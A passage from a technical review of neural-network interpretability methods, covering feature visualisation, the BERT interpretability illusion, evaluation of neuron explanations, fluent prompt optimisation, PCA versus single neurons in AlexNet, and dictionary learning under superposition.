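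Fel and colleagues report that MACO gives significantly better results than earlier methods, both by eye and on several new measures. But the measures apply only to images optimised for class scores, and one of them is how closely an image resembles real images of its class. MACO takes its magnitudes from real images, which may give it an advantage on this measure regardless of what the network has learned.

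A stronger prior, such as a generator trained on photographs, again makes it hard to tell where an image's content comes from. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, give the example of a generator that has learned to draw faces, where a face in the image may reflect the generator's training rather than what the target responds to. MACO is less prone to this problem because the average magnitudes it uses contain no shapes.

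Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, criticise MACO for a different reason. They group it with *Feature Visualization* and VITAL, a method from 2025, because all three search for an image with an extreme score while restricting what it can look like. They argue that such an image can differ greatly from the images that normally activate the target, and that the restrictions can introduce artefacts. They also criticise collections of top real examples, because if a researcher keeps every photograph above some threshold, many will be only just above it, and a small change in the threshold can replace many of them.

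Their own method produces a varied set of images. It starts from the probability p(x) of each natural image x and makes images with a higher score s(x) more likely:

q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(β·s(x)),

where β sets how strongly the score counts. Suppose two photographs are equally common and have scores of 1 and 3. With β = 1, the one with the higher score becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. Of all the distributions with the same average score, q is the closest to natural images by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

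Nobody knows p(x) exactly, so the researchers approximate it with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic image in many small steps. At each step, they also adjust the image to raise its score.

The new method was tested on DINOv3, a recent vision network, using 100 directions learned from its activations. Raters saw four images for each direction, described what the images had in common, and scored how clear this was from 1 to 4. Four human raters gave the new method an average of 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a method that steers a diffusion model through text prompts. The raters' descriptions were also most similar to each other for the new method.

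The ratings are good evidence that the images are easier to interpret, but they don't show that the interpretations are correct. The raters didn't have to predict which photographs would activate the direction, and the published ratings don't include real images for comparison. A diffusion model might also produce four clear pictures whose common theme is only part of what activates the direction. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their prior may favour natural-looking content and miss unnatural patterns that the network responds to.

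### The highest activation and the clearest image

Researchers who optimise several images for one target often have to choose which to show. Bladon and Bent found that the image with the highest activation isn't always the clearest. They studied TRIBE v2, a network that predicts human brain activity from a video network's activations. They optimised still images for seven brain regions, starting from five different random images for each, without a generator or any other learned prior.

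One target was the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other objects. All five images contained parts of faces, such as eyes or noses, but the one with the highest predicted activation wasn't clearly the most face-like. In a separate comparison, a colour image and a grey one had almost the same predicted activation (0.343 and 0.339). The colour image had fine, unnatural texture on top of the face, which the researchers think contributed to its activation. They recommend looking at several images before choosing one, rather than relying on activation alone.

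The researchers judged the images themselves, so their judgments are only weak evidence of what other people would find clear. A researcher who chooses by eye and expects a face may also pick the image that best confirms that expectation.

The predicted activations also show how extreme optimised images can be. The grey image reached 0.339, while a photograph of a face reached only 0.080. The researchers tried one photograph, so the ratio of about four to one is rough.

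### Single neurons and combinations

The experiments by Borowski, Zimmermann and their colleagues tested only single neurons. In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues explicitly assume that each feature corresponds to one neuron. They note that participants' success gives this assumption some support but doesn't rule out features that several neurons represent together. Borowski and colleagues had already suggested that future experiments test combinations of neurons. In 2026, researchers adapted their task to compare single neurons with learned dictionary elements.

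A few tests have used optimised images for combinations of neurons. Zhou and colleagues used directions in DINOv3 that each combine many neurons. The atlas images that pathologists labelled were optimised for averaged activation vectors, and the pathologists agreed less about these than about real images of tissue. But both studies measured how clear or consistent people's interpretations were, not whether people could predict activations.

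Each target in the TRIBE v2 study is also a combination, but of the network's outputs rather than of neurons in one of its layers. The target for the fusiform face area, for instance, is the average predicted activity at 104 points on the brain's surface. When Bladon and Bent maximised such an average alone, the images tended to activate many regions at once, so they subtracted the average activity in the rest of the brain. Even then, an image optimised for one combination could activate another more strongly. The image for the visual area V3 produced a predicted activation of 0.179 there and 0.251 in the neighbouring area V4.

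The results for single neurons may not carry over to directions that combine several. Suppose a researcher repeated Borowski's task for two neurons and the direction (1, 1)/√2. Photographs with activations (8, 0) and (4, 4) have the same score, so the top real examples could include both. These examples might help people predict the score better than an optimised image would if it only showed a blend of the two neurons' patterns. But people could predict the score without knowing whether the neurons fire together. To test whether they know this, the researcher would have to show them both photographs and ask which one activates both neurons. None of these studies included such a question.

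## Directions in BERT that change meaning with the dataset

In the human tests on GoogLeNet, the real reference images and the photographs people had to judge both came from ImageNet. Top real examples can do well in such a test even if they describe a neuron's behaviour only on ImageNet. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) checked for this problem in a language model by examining the same neurons on four collections of text.

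BERT, which Google released in 2018, splits text into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks). Each layer computes an activation vector for every token, much as a layer of GoogLeNet does for every position in an image. BERT also adds a marker to the start of its input, and researchers often use the marker's vector to represent the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues recorded this vector, which has 768 numbers, from the last of BERT-base's 12 layers for 624,712 sentences. They then ranked the sentences in each dataset by the dot product of each sentence's vector with a direction.

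Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each collection, but the meaning kept changing.

| Collection | Sentences | Top examples for neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Questions about what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | Events, with the date at the start of the sentence |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character taking something out of a coat, pocket or briefcase |

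The fourth collection was a random sample of 203,736 Wikipedia sentences.

### What the annotators found

To find out how common this was, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron or a random direction, and others contained sentences chosen at random. Two people judged whether each set had a pattern, which could be a topic, a shared phrase or a structural property such as length. They knew which collection the set came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or random ones.

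| Set of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Top sentences clearly had more in common than random ones, but the patterns often changed from one collection to another. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. The average would have been 1 if every neuron had kept a single meaning. Some of the excess may be due to annotators recording several patterns for the same ten sentences in a collection. The samples were also small, with five to eight neuron sets per collection.

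In BERT, random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, unlike in the vision networks whose activations Bau and colleagues rotated. If almost any direction produces a convincing list of sentences, such a list is weak evidence that the network uses that direction for anything.

### Each dataset fills its own region

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations for the illusion. The first is that each collection occupies its own part of activation space. The four collections formed distinct clusters on a UMAP layout, and a linear classifier, which separates groups of points with flat boundaries, predicted with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from.

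A neuron can seem to mean different things in different datasets because the activations of other neurons also differ. Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B. A ranges from 0 to 5 in both datasets, while B is always 1 for Quora questions and 9 for Wikipedia sentences. The sentences that activate A most are then at (5, 1) in Quora and (5, 9) in Wikipedia. They activate A equally but are 8 apart in activation space, so they may be about entirely different things. A researcher who sees that the top Quora questions are about songs, and concludes that A represents songs, has attributed the meaning of the combination (5, 1) to A alone.

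The top examples from different collections can also differ greatly in strength. Across all neurons and pairs of collections, the ranges of the top ten scores overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one collection scored higher than every top sentence from the other. A neuron's strongest examples in a collection of novels may therefore be only moderate compared with those in Wikipedia.

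This is more serious than an atlas leaving out combinations that its photographs don't contain. Here the researcher sees a real pattern in real examples, but the pattern doesn't extend to other text. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets.

### Clusters that look like directions

Separate regions explain why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. The second explanation is that BERT places similar sentences near each other. The researchers distinguish three ways in which this space could represent a concept such as mathematics:

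- A global concept has a direction along which mathematical sentences become more common, wherever one starts.
- A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region that one collection occupies.
- A local concept is a cluster of mathematical sentences, with no direction along which they become steadily more common.

A local concept can still produce a convincing list of top examples. If its cluster happens to lie at the far end of a direction, sentences from that cluster fill the list, even though moving along the direction elsewhere in the space doesn't lead to more mathematical sentences.

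To test this, the researchers compared the similarities among a direction's top sentences with the similarities between each top sentence and its ten nearest neighbours in the full space. If the top sentences come from one cluster, the two sets of similarities should overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0004), but both overlaps are small. The result is good evidence that clusters contribute to the patterns, but weaker evidence for the researchers' claim that clusters are the main source.

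They also found some global directions by looking at the whole range of activations. For each neuron, they divided the sentences into five equal groups from lowest to highest activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. The count rose or fell steadily for 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs, depending on the collection, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four collections, so most of the apparent directions in one collection were not global. That 1.9% is still far more than chance would produce, but many of the tokens involved were very common, such as quotation marks, "can" and "is".

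A few unusual sentences also appeared in many neurons' top-ten lists. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The 1% of Quora sentences farthest from the others on average filled 48% of all the places in the lists. In studies of co-firing, a map like NeuroCartography, which groups neurons by their shared top examples, could therefore link two neurons only because both respond to the same few outliers. But outliers don't explain the illusion, which persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

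The third explanation is that people see patterns that aren't there. At least one annotator found a pattern in about half of the random sets. Some annotators also recorded many more patterns than others, with the number per direction ranging from 0.56 to 1.6.

The study covers one model, mainly its last layer. The researchers also looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believe the illusion occurs there too.

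### The middle of the range

Ten sentences are about 0.006% of the Quora collection, so even if all ten share a real pattern, they don't show what the neuron does on the rest. The human tests on vision networks had a similar limit, since people's accuracy fell sharply when the photographs were slightly less extreme.

Top examples are especially likely to miss combinations of neurons. Suppose neurons A and B each reach 10 on their own top inputs, where the other neuron is at 0, and a third kind of input activates both at 4. The third kind won't appear among the top examples for either neuron, or for the direction (1, 1)/√2, because (4, 4) scores 5.66 in that direction and (10, 0) scores 7.07. If the network represents something by activating both neurons moderately, a researcher who looks only at top examples won't find it.

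A similar problem affects written explanations of neurons, which researchers usually evaluate by asking people whether an explanation fits the top inputs. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures only recall, the share of highly activating inputs that fit the explanation. For example, if a neuron fires only for dogs, the explanation "animal" gets a perfect score because it fits all the top photographs, even though cats and birds don't activate the neuron.

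The final version of this work, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), instead measures the correlation between activation and explanation over a whole dataset of N inputs:

ρ = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐσ_c).

Here aᵢ is the neuron's value on input i, and cᵢ is 1 if the input contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. μₐ and μ_c are the means, and σₐ and σ_c are the standard deviations. Inputs with a cat but low activation now count against "animal", and so do inputs with high activation but no animal.

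Calculating cᵢ requires someone to label every input. For 50,000 images, this costs about $600 per explanation. A random sample would be cheaper, but might contain no example of a rare concept. The researchers use SigLIP, a model that matches images to text, to estimate which images contain the concept. They sample an image more often if this estimate and the neuron's activation suggest that the image contributes a lot to the correlation, and draw a fifth of the sample uniformly. They weight each image to correct for how likely they were to choose it. This reduces the number of images they need to label by a factor of about 13.

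Human error is the other difficulty. The raters, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, were wrong about 23% of the time. If 10 images out of 1,000 contain a concept, a rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 8 of them but also wrongly mark about 228 others. *Beyond Top Activations* therefore uses Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 5%, three positive ratings out of three give a probability of 66%, and two out of three give only 15%. A majority vote would count both as a definite yes. The Bayesian method needs about a third as many ratings, and the two techniques together reduce the cost by a factor of about 40.

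Oikarinen and colleagues used these techniques to compare five methods of explaining neurons, on 100 neurons from each of two ImageNet networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Three people rated each of 180 images per neuron. The best method, Linear Explanations, reached an average correlation of only about 0.2, which means that the presence of the concept accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Linear Explanations was the only one of the five designed to explain the whole range of activations, which probably helped it. But it uses SigLIP to produce its explanations, and SigLIP also supplied the prior for combining the ratings, so its lead may be partly due to an evaluation that favoured it.

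The low correlations suggest that one concept rarely describes a neuron well over its full range, though they may be partly due to the explanations rather than the neurons. The correlation still depends on the dataset, so a high value on ImageNet wouldn't rule out an illusion like the one in BERT.

### Why text resists gradient ascent

Image optimisation can't be applied directly to text, although it might seem to avoid the illusion because it doesn't require a collection of text. A researcher optimising an image can make a pixel slightly brighter and repeat this thousands of times. A token can't be changed slightly because it must come from the model's fixed vocabulary, which in BERT's case has 30,522 tokens, none of them a small step from "dog" towards "cat".

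The model converts every token into a vector, called its embedding, and gradient ascent can change that vector smoothly. But the result usually isn't the embedding of any token, and replacing it with the nearest token embedding may remove most of the activation.

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) measured how far such results are from words. For each of 924 neurons across BERT's 12 layers, they optimised a one-token input that could be any weighted mixture of the vocabulary. The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the most activating real word. Their average cosine similarity to the closest word was 0.124, lower than the similarity between "sofa" and "unit" (0.15). For 99.7% of the neurons, the word closest to the optimised input wasn't the one that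 activated the neuron most.

They then optimised inputs to maximise the average activation of a group of neurons. For each of 100 words, the group consisted of the neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's highest activation for any word. With 10 neurons per group, the original word was never the closest to the optimised input. It was the closest in 48% of cases with 100 neurons and in 67% with 250. The input for the "crowd" group, for example, was closest to "crowd", "crowds" and "audience".

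Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons don't encode words, but that groups of 250 to 450 might. The first conclusion is uncertain because they didn't restrict the search for optimised inputs. As they acknowledge, these inputs may be adversarial, like the noisy images that unrestricted gradient ascent produces in GoogLeNet. The result for groups shows that 250 activations can contain enough information to recover a word. However, they chose each group by its response to that word, so it doesn't show that BERT uses the group as a unit.

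### Searching among real tokens

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, searched only among real tokens. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), starts with eight random prompts of 12 tokens. It uses the gradient to estimate how much placing each vocabulary token at each position would raise the objective, and keeps the best 512 candidates per position. Because replacing a token is a large step, the estimate can be wrong. EPO therefore makes 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token replaced, and runs the model on all of them. It keeps the best and repeats the process 300 times.

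High activation alone favours gibberish, so the objective also rewards fluency:

L(t) = f(t) − λH(t),

where f(t) is the activation for prompt t, and H(t) measures how improbable a language model finds its tokens on average. Each of the eight prompts has a different λ, so the researcher gets a range of results from fluent text with lower activation to near-gibberish with higher activation.

The researchers applied EPO to Pythia-12B, an open language model. Neuron 5 in layer 10 responded to phrases about examples, such as "for example" and "i.e.", and to the misspelling "exmaple". It responded even more strongly to unnatural combinations such as "i.e. for example". The optimised prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the top examples of similar fluency from 500 million tokens of real text. Some of these prompts are unlikely to appear in any dataset, and they suggest that the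 neuron adds up evidence from several phrases.

But optimisation, like top examples, shows only what produces the highest activations. Activations above 5 came mainly from phrases about examples, but many unrelated prompts produced values up to 5. The search is also unreliable. In 60 runs from different random prompts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, whereas Erhan and colleagues' nine random starts mostly led to the same image.

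Thompson and colleagues also tried 50 random directions in each of seven layers. EPO reached higher scores than a search through 100 million tokens of text, but when they allowed only reasonably fluent prompts, the text search did slightly better.

### Recent work on learned directions

More recent studies mostly optimise prompts to activate dictionary elements. These are directions learned from many activation vectors so that each vector is approximately a sum of a few of them. *ContextBench* (2025) tests how well different methods write fluent text that activates 205 such elements in Gemma and Llama models. One method it introduces keeps the most activating tokens and has a second language model rewrite the rest. Like an image generator, the second model makes it harder to tell which parts of the result come from the model under study.

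Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, worked with 486 elements from six layers of Gemma 2 2B and found that the gradient estimate poorly predicted which replacements would help. It occasionally identified very good ones, but useful replacements were spread almost evenly across the ranking of candidates. Runs from the same starting prompt also ended far apart, with a median spread of 20% of the highest activation in the dataset.

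The ADAPT method first builds several groups of prompts by adding likely tokens, then improves each group separately so that one early success doesn't displace the others. It mixes token replacements chosen using the gradient with ones to which the language model assigns high probability. ADAPT reached a higher activation than EPO for 78.6% of the elements. It reached a higher activation than Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the simpler method on which EPO is based, for 70.4%.

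Three raters, one of them an author, also found ADAPT's prompts the easiest to interpret. Adding a fluency penalty to Greedy Coordinate Gradient did not significantly change their ratings. But the raters saw an explanation and the top dataset examples for each element, and gave full marks only when the prompt showed the same pattern. The ratings therefore measure agreement with real examples, so they can't show that the optimised prompts correct an illusion in those examples.

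Cardoso and colleagues also optimised prompts for two elements together. A plain sum of the activations can reward a prompt that activates only one element, so they used

(f₁^0.1 + f₂^0.1)^10,

where f₁ and f₂ are the two activations. The following values show how strongly this favours prompts that activate both.

| Activations | Plain sum | Cardoso and colleagues' objective |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | 8 | 8 |
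| (7, 1) | 8 | about 2,840 |
| (4, 4) | 8 | 4,096 |

The method worked for some pairs in which one element responds to a broad context and the other to particular words. The examples include an element for the Marvel films and another for words such as "little". It didn't work for every pair. ADAPT measures activation at the last token of the prompt, so two elements that each require a different word there can't both be highly active. But a failed search doesn't prove that two elements are incompatible, because these searches often miss strong prompts even for a single element.

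## Principal components against single neurons in AlexNet

A researcher must choose a combination of neurons before optimising an image or a prompt for it. One option is to calculate directions from the activation vectors of many real inputs. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for this, finds the directions along which the vectors vary most.

### Directions of greatest variance

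PCA starts from N activation vectors h₁ to h_N and their mean μ. The first principal component is the direction v, of length 1, along which the scores have the largest variance:

v₁ = argmax (1/N) Σ ((hᵢ − μ)·v)².

*Principal Component Networks* (2020) defines the second component as the direction of highest variance among those perpendicular to the first. Every later component is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so a layer of 512 neurons has at most 512 components. The components' variances add up to the same total as the neurons' variances, so the variance of any component or neuron can be given as a share of that total.

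The invented patch sets P and Q show what PCA adds to looking at single neurons. Two neurons never fire together in P and always fire together in Q. Each neuron has a variance of 4 in both sets, so the total variance is 8 in each set.

| Direction | Share of the variance in P | Share of the variance in Q |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A alone | 50% | 50% |
| Neuron B alone | 50% | 50% |
| (1, 1)/√2 | 0% | 100% |
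| (1, −1)/√2 | 100% | 0% |

The first component is (1, −1)/√2 in P and (1, 1)/√2 in Q, so PCA distinguishes the two sets, while the neurons' individual variances don't. In P, one end of the component corresponds to dog heads facing left and the other to dog heads facing right. In Q, both neurons fire at one end and neither fires at the other.

A principal component summarises which neurons fire together, so it has the same limits as other measures of co-firing. It depends on the photographs used, and it can't show whether two neurons that always fire together detect the same thing.

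### A series of images for each component

In neuroscience, a tuning dimension is a property of the stimulus, such as the angle of an edge, that accounts for much of the variation in a group of neurons. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), Dey, Taylor and colleagues tried to find such properties automatically in GoogLeNet. They recorded a million activation vectors in the same way as Carter and colleagues and calculated components from them. Along each component they chose 32 evenly spaced points between the lowest and highest recorded scores. They converted each point back into an activation vector and optimised an image for it. A person then looked through the images in order for a property that changed from one end to the other.

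The directions and their ranges come from real activations, but the optimiser produces the pictures, and some points between the ends of a range may not match any real input. For P, the series would run from (4, 0) to (0, 4) through (2, 2), which no patch produces.

The optimiser maximised the cosine similarity between the target vector and the image's activation vectors, averaged over all positions. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so weak and strong activation in the same direction would produce the same image in Q, where the targets run from (0, 0) to (4, 4).

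### The test on Gabor filters

To check the method, the researchers built a layer whose tuning dimensions they already knew, using 28 Gabor filters. Each filter responds to a small patch of stripes that fades out at the edges. GoogLeNet's first layer also contains 28 similar filters. The synthetic filters differed in the frequency, angle and phase of their stripes. Phase determines where the light and dark stripes fall.

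The researchers compared PCA with three other methods. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for directions whose scores are statistically independent, and these need not be perpendicular. Non-negative matrix factorisation is the method that *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses to find neuron groups. Locally linear embedding is designed to preserve each vector's relation to its nearest neighbours. The results were the same with three dimensions as with six.

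| Method | Frequency | Angle | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent component analysis | Found | Found | Found |
| Principal component analysis | Found | Missed | Found |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Locally linear embedding | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA missed the angle because its components have to be perpendicular. For the non-negative method, the pictures showed no meaningful change along any dimension, which they suspect is because the method does not allow negative values.

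Cosine similarity may be a simpler explanation. If the other dimensions stay at zero, all the points along a non-negative dimension are multiples of one vector, so they have the same best image, as in Q. PCA and ICA avoid this because they add the mean vector back, so the angle usually changes along the series. The test is therefore weak evidence against non-negative directions.

The researchers then examined GoogLeNet's first two layers. Olah and colleagues had already sorted these neurons into families by hand, which suggested seven properties to expect: frequency, angle, phase and four colour contrasts. With 16 components, ICA found all seven in both layers. PCA missed the contrast between green and red in both layers, and frequency in the first. It found the others, including angle in both layers, so perpendicular components don't always hide angle.

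"Found" here means that the researchers recognised an expected property in a series of pictures. They warn that people notice the changes they are looking for, and they published the series so that others could check. With sixteen series, they also had many chances to see seven properties. The researchers left the later layers for future work, partly because nobody had a clear list of properties to expect there.

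### Forty-two components or 2,782 neurons

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares principal components with single neurons in every layer of AlexNet. The comparison goes back to Dey's thesis, *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization* (2021), which replaced the earlier way of making pictures with a simpler one.

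The layer fc1 comes directly after AlexNet's convolutional layers. Each of its 4,096 neurons takes input from the whole previous layer, so a photograph produces only one activation vector there. The first 42 components account for 80% of the variance in fc1. Dey and colleagues needed the 2,782 highest-variance neurons to reach the same share. Interpreting one series took about two minutes in the 2020 study. At that rate, the 42 components would take under an hour and a half and the 2,782 neurons about 93 hours.

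No 42 perpendicular directions can carry more variance than the first 42 principal components, so PCA was certain to capture at least as much variance as the same number of single neurons. If all the neurons had the same variance and were uncorrelated, 3,277 components would be needed to reach 80% of the variance. Only 42 were needed, which means that neurons in fc1 vary together to a great extent.

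However, someone could record fewer than 2,782 neurons and still know what the layer is doing. That figure is based only on each neuron's own variance, not on how well the neuron predicts others. In Q, neuron A accounts for half the variance, but B's value can be predicted exactly from A's.

### Removing directions from the network

Variance describes the activations but not what the network does with them. Dey and colleagues therefore removed directions from AlexNet's layers, one after another, and measured its accuracy on ImageNet's validation images. Removing a direction v from an activation vector h leaves

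h − (h·v)v.

Removing a single neuron sets its value to zero. The researchers removed components and neurons from highest variance to lowest, and then in reverse order. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons.

The two patch sets show why this could happen. If we remove (1, −1)/√2 from the vectors in P, both (4, 0) and (0, 4) become (2, 2), and later layers can no longer distinguish left-facing heads from right-facing ones. If we set A to zero instead, the vectors become (0, 0) and (0, 4), which are still different. Removing (1, 1)/√2 from the vectors in Q makes them all identical, but if we remove only one neuron, they still differ in the other neuron's activation.

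The test still partly repeats the variance result. Removing 42 components from fc1 removes 80% of the variance, far more than removing 42 neurons does, so the larger fall in accuracy is unsurprising. Removing 42 components in one run and 2,782 neurons in another, which would equalise the variance removed, would better show whether components matter more than neurons for the same amount of variance.

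Removal can also create combinations the network has never processed. No patch in P produces (2, 2), so some of the damage could come from later layers handling an unfamiliar vector, not only from the loss of information.

### Telling an ordered series from a shuffled one

Dey and colleagues also tested whether people could follow the pictures, which were patches of real images, unlike those in the 2020 study. For each point along a component or neuron, they looked for the patches whose activation vectors were closest to that point. They preferred this to maximising activation, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of one direction.

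Each of 22 participants saw two versions of a series, one in the correct order and one shuffled, and had to pick the one that changed coherently from left to right. A participant who guessed would be right half the time. On average, participants did better with components than with neurons in every layer. The gap was largest in the second convolutional layer and in the first two fully connected layers, fc1 and fc2.

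A series has an advantage over top real examples because it covers the whole range of a direction, not just the highest activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a small part of its causal effect. But people can put pictures in order without understanding the direction. For example, they can easily recognise a series that gets steadily darker, even if the darkness is only correlated with what the neurons detect. Unlike participants in Borowski's experiments, these participants also didn't have to predict how the network would respond to a new photograph.

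The choice of patches may have put neurons at a disadvantage. The squared distance to a target in fc1 is a sum over 4,096 axes, and moving the target along one neuron's axis changes only one term. The other 4,095 terms largely determine which patches are closest, so the series might look random even if the neuron has a clear meaning.

This affects components less because each important one carries more of the variance. The first 42 in fc1 carry an average of 1.9% each, about 66 times the average for the 2,782 neurons. Choosing patches by the neuron's value alone would have shown more fairly what changes along its axis.

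Bau and colleagues found that rotated axes matched far fewer concepts than AlexNet's neurons did, which seems to contradict the study. But they rotated the axes at random, while PCA chooses its directions from the data. They also counted matches with labelled concepts in the last convolutional layer, which isn't among the layers where components had the largest advantage. A direction could produce a smooth series of pictures without matching any single label.

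### Variance and importance

A direction can have high variance without being important to the network. Dey and colleagues recorded the neurons' values before the ReLU. A neuron with a value of −2 on half the photographs and −10 on the rest has a variance of 16, but the ReLU sets its output to zero on all of them. PCA on the pre-ReLU values treats that variation like any other, although the rest of the network never receives it.

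*Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (2023) examined how the variance carried by principal components relates to classification accuracy in ResNet-18, a later image network, using the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The researchers trained simple classifiers on different numbers of components from each layer. In the second half of the network, the components needed for 90% of the classification accuracy carried only 20% to 40% of the variance, so most of the variance there contributed little to accuracy.

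Low-variance components could also be useful. Two classifiers, one that labels an image by its nearest neighbours and one that uses the nearest class average, were most accurate with about the first 100 components. A support vector machine, which fits a boundary between classes, improved further when given low-variance components too. These classifiers show what information a layer contains, but ResNet-18 may not use all of it.

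There is better evidence that the high-variance components are important as a group. *Principal Component Networks* rebuilt image networks so that their layers worked in the space of these components, with up to 23.8 times fewer parameters and no loss of accuracy. But this is evidence that the whole space is important, not each component. Rotating 42 components among themselves gives 42 other directions that cover the same space and carry the same total variance. Removing these directions from fc1 would reduce accuracy by the same amount as removing the original components, so that result can't show that any single component is meaningful.

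### When features aren't perpendicular

PCA can give misleading directions even when every feature contributes equally to the variance. Suppose a network represents one feature by the direction (1, 0) and another, 45 degrees away, by (1, 1)/√2, and that the two features vary independently with equal variance. The first principal component lies halfway between them, at about (0.92, 0.38), and accounts for 85% of the variance. The second is perpendicular to the first, at about (−0.38, 0.92). Neither component matches a feature, and a series of pictures along the first would mix the two features.

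ICA can recover both directions in this example if at most one of the features follows a bell curve. Its success with the Gabor filters is consistent with that. But standard ICA, like PCA, finds at most as many directions as there are neurons. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a layer can have more features than neurons, and both methods will then miss some features or mix them together.

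### Networks after AlexNet

The 2025 paper limits its conclusion to networks like AlexNet, which dates from 2012. Its interactive demonstration also includes components for two ResNets and a vision transformer, but shows neurons only for AlexNet. The demonstration therefore doesn't show whether components are easier to interpret than neurons in the newer networks.

Some of the pattern does appear in later networks. *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation* tracked neurons and components as ResNet-50 learned to classify ImageNet photographs. The researchers calculated the components from the trained network, then measured how far each had developed at earlier stages. The components with the most variance were almost fully developed early in training. This suggests they reflect something about how the network learns, but it doesn't test whether people can interpret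 them.

Neurons may be a better choice of unit in language models than in AlexNet. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in certain layers of these models are as sparse as the dictionary elements that researchers learn to replace them, meaning that a similarly small number of units can account for a computation. This doesn't contradict the AlexNet result, because a component can carry a large share of the variance across all inputs while a few neurons account for the model's behaviour on a single input.

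## Learned dictionaries against single neurons in ResNet50 and VGG16

Unlike PCA, dictionary learning can find more directions in a layer than there are neurons, and these directions, called dictionary elements, need not be perpendicular. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether people find such elements easier to understand than single neurons in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. The latest version of their study, from March 2026, covers three experiments and 481 participants.

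### More features than neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* examines very small networks that have to compress several numbers, called features, into a narrower layer and then recover them. One network compresses five features into two dimensions. If the features are usually active together, the network represents the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. If each feature is zero 80% of the time, the network stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five in directions that point to the corners of a pentagon.

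Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart. When one feature has the value 1 and the rest are zero, the score is 1 along its own direction, about 0.31 along the two nearest directions and about −0.81 along the other two. A ReLU removes the negative scores, and subtracting a small constant before the ReLU removes the scores of 0.31 too. This method fails if several features are active at once. If two features 144 degrees apart both have the value 1, each scores only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them scores 0.62. Superposition therefore works best for features that are rarely active.

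A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so larger layers have room for far more of them.

Suppose neurons A and B represent cats by the direction (1, 0), cars by (0, 1) and birds by (1, 1)/√2. Neuron A then fires for cats and birds, and B fires for cars and birds, so both are polysemantic. The layer represents a bird only through the two neurons together, and the vector (4, 4) is ambiguous because it could come from a bird or from a cat and a car in the same patch. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a similar example with colours, in which red and blue each have an axis and purple lies at (1, 1). It also points out that polysemantic neurons are unavoidable once features outnumber neurons.

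The pentagon evidence comes from tiny networks trained on artificial data. The researchers who trained them say it is very unclear how far the results apply to real networks.

### Two ways to learn a dictionary

Dictionary learning starts from a matrix A of recorded activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and approximates it as

A ≈ ZDᵀ.

Each column of D is a dictionary element, with one weight per neuron. Each row of Z is a code, which gives the amount of each element in one input. Non-negative matrix factorisation minimises the squared error of this approximation while allowing no negative numbers in D or Z. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses it to find neuron groups in a single photograph.

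In patch set P, the activations are (4, 0) or (0, 4). An exact non-negative factorisation with two elements must return the neurons themselves, (1, 0) and (0, 1), because no other non-negative directions can produce both kinds of patch. Unlike PCA, the factorisation gives the left-facing and right-facing dog heads separate directions. In patch set Q, the activations are (4, 4) or (0, 0), and a single element, (1, 1), reproduces them all.

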